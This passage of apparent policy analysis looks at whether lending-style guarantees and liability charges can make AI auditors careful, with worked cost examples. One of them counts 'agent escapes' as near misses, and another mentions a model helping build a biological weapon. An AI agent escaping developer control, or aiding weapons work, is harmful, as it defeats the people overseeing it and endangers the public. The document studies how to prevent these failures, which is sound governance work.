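Routine harms, such as data leaks or faulty advice to customers, fit the lending model best. They occur often, and a business that suffers one usually knows which system was involved. Suppose careful work costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by 20 percentage points. If the chance of payment is 80% and the discount for delay is 0.95, the auditor needs to bear only 13% of the loss, or $1.3 million, for careful work to be worth its cost. A small firm can afford that, so an insurer or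 the state could cover most of the rest.

A guarantee modeled on lending works for AI audits only if the contract says what the auditor must check, the developer keeps reliable logs, and the auditor is liable when it falls short. The guarantor must also limit its total payments for any one model, since a single defect can cause losses at many businesses at once. Private insurers may be able to cover these losses without a public guarantee once they have enough data.

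For larger harms that insurers can still cover, such as the $1 billion loss in the example, only part of the lending model applies. Someone with money at stake must still have a reason to look closely, but a small auditor can't fill that role. The developer should keep a large share of the loss, and its insurer should keep enough to make careful audits worth buying. Back-checks and withheld fees should be used to keep the auditor careful. The state could cover part of the insurer's loss if the insurer still had about $200 million at risk, but a guarantee that reduced its stake to $50 million would leave it with too little reason to pay for careful audits. The law would also have to make the developer clearly liable, and investigators would need the power to establish what happened.

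The lending model fails for catastrophes. Suppose careful work costing $2 million lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents $100 million of expected harm, 50 times its cost. Suppose also that the chance of payment is only 10%, because the evidence may be lost and the companies bankrupt, and that the discount is still 0.8. The auditor must then bear $25 billion of the loss for careful work to be worth its cost to the auditor, far more than any AI auditor has or any insurer offers. The state can promise to help the victims, but changing the share it guarantees will not make a small auditor careful.

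A scheme could instead charge auditors for near misses, which are more like loan defaults. Suppose careful work cuts the expected number of agent escapes at a developer from six a year to three, and the auditor owes $1 million for each escape traced to a weakness its audit should have covered. If investigators trace 90% of these escapes, careful work saves the auditor $2.7 million a year, more than the $2 million it costs. The careful auditor would still owe an average of $2.7 million a year for the remaining escapes and would have to recover that through its fee. Someone other than the auditor and the developer would have to count the escapes, since both would gain by overlooking them.

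These charges would encourage auditors to look for the kinds of failure that produce near misses, but they would do little to prevent a disaster that comes without warning, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. For those risks, regulators would have to require specific tests, have government experts repeat some of them, and be able to stop a developer from training or releasing a model until it passes.
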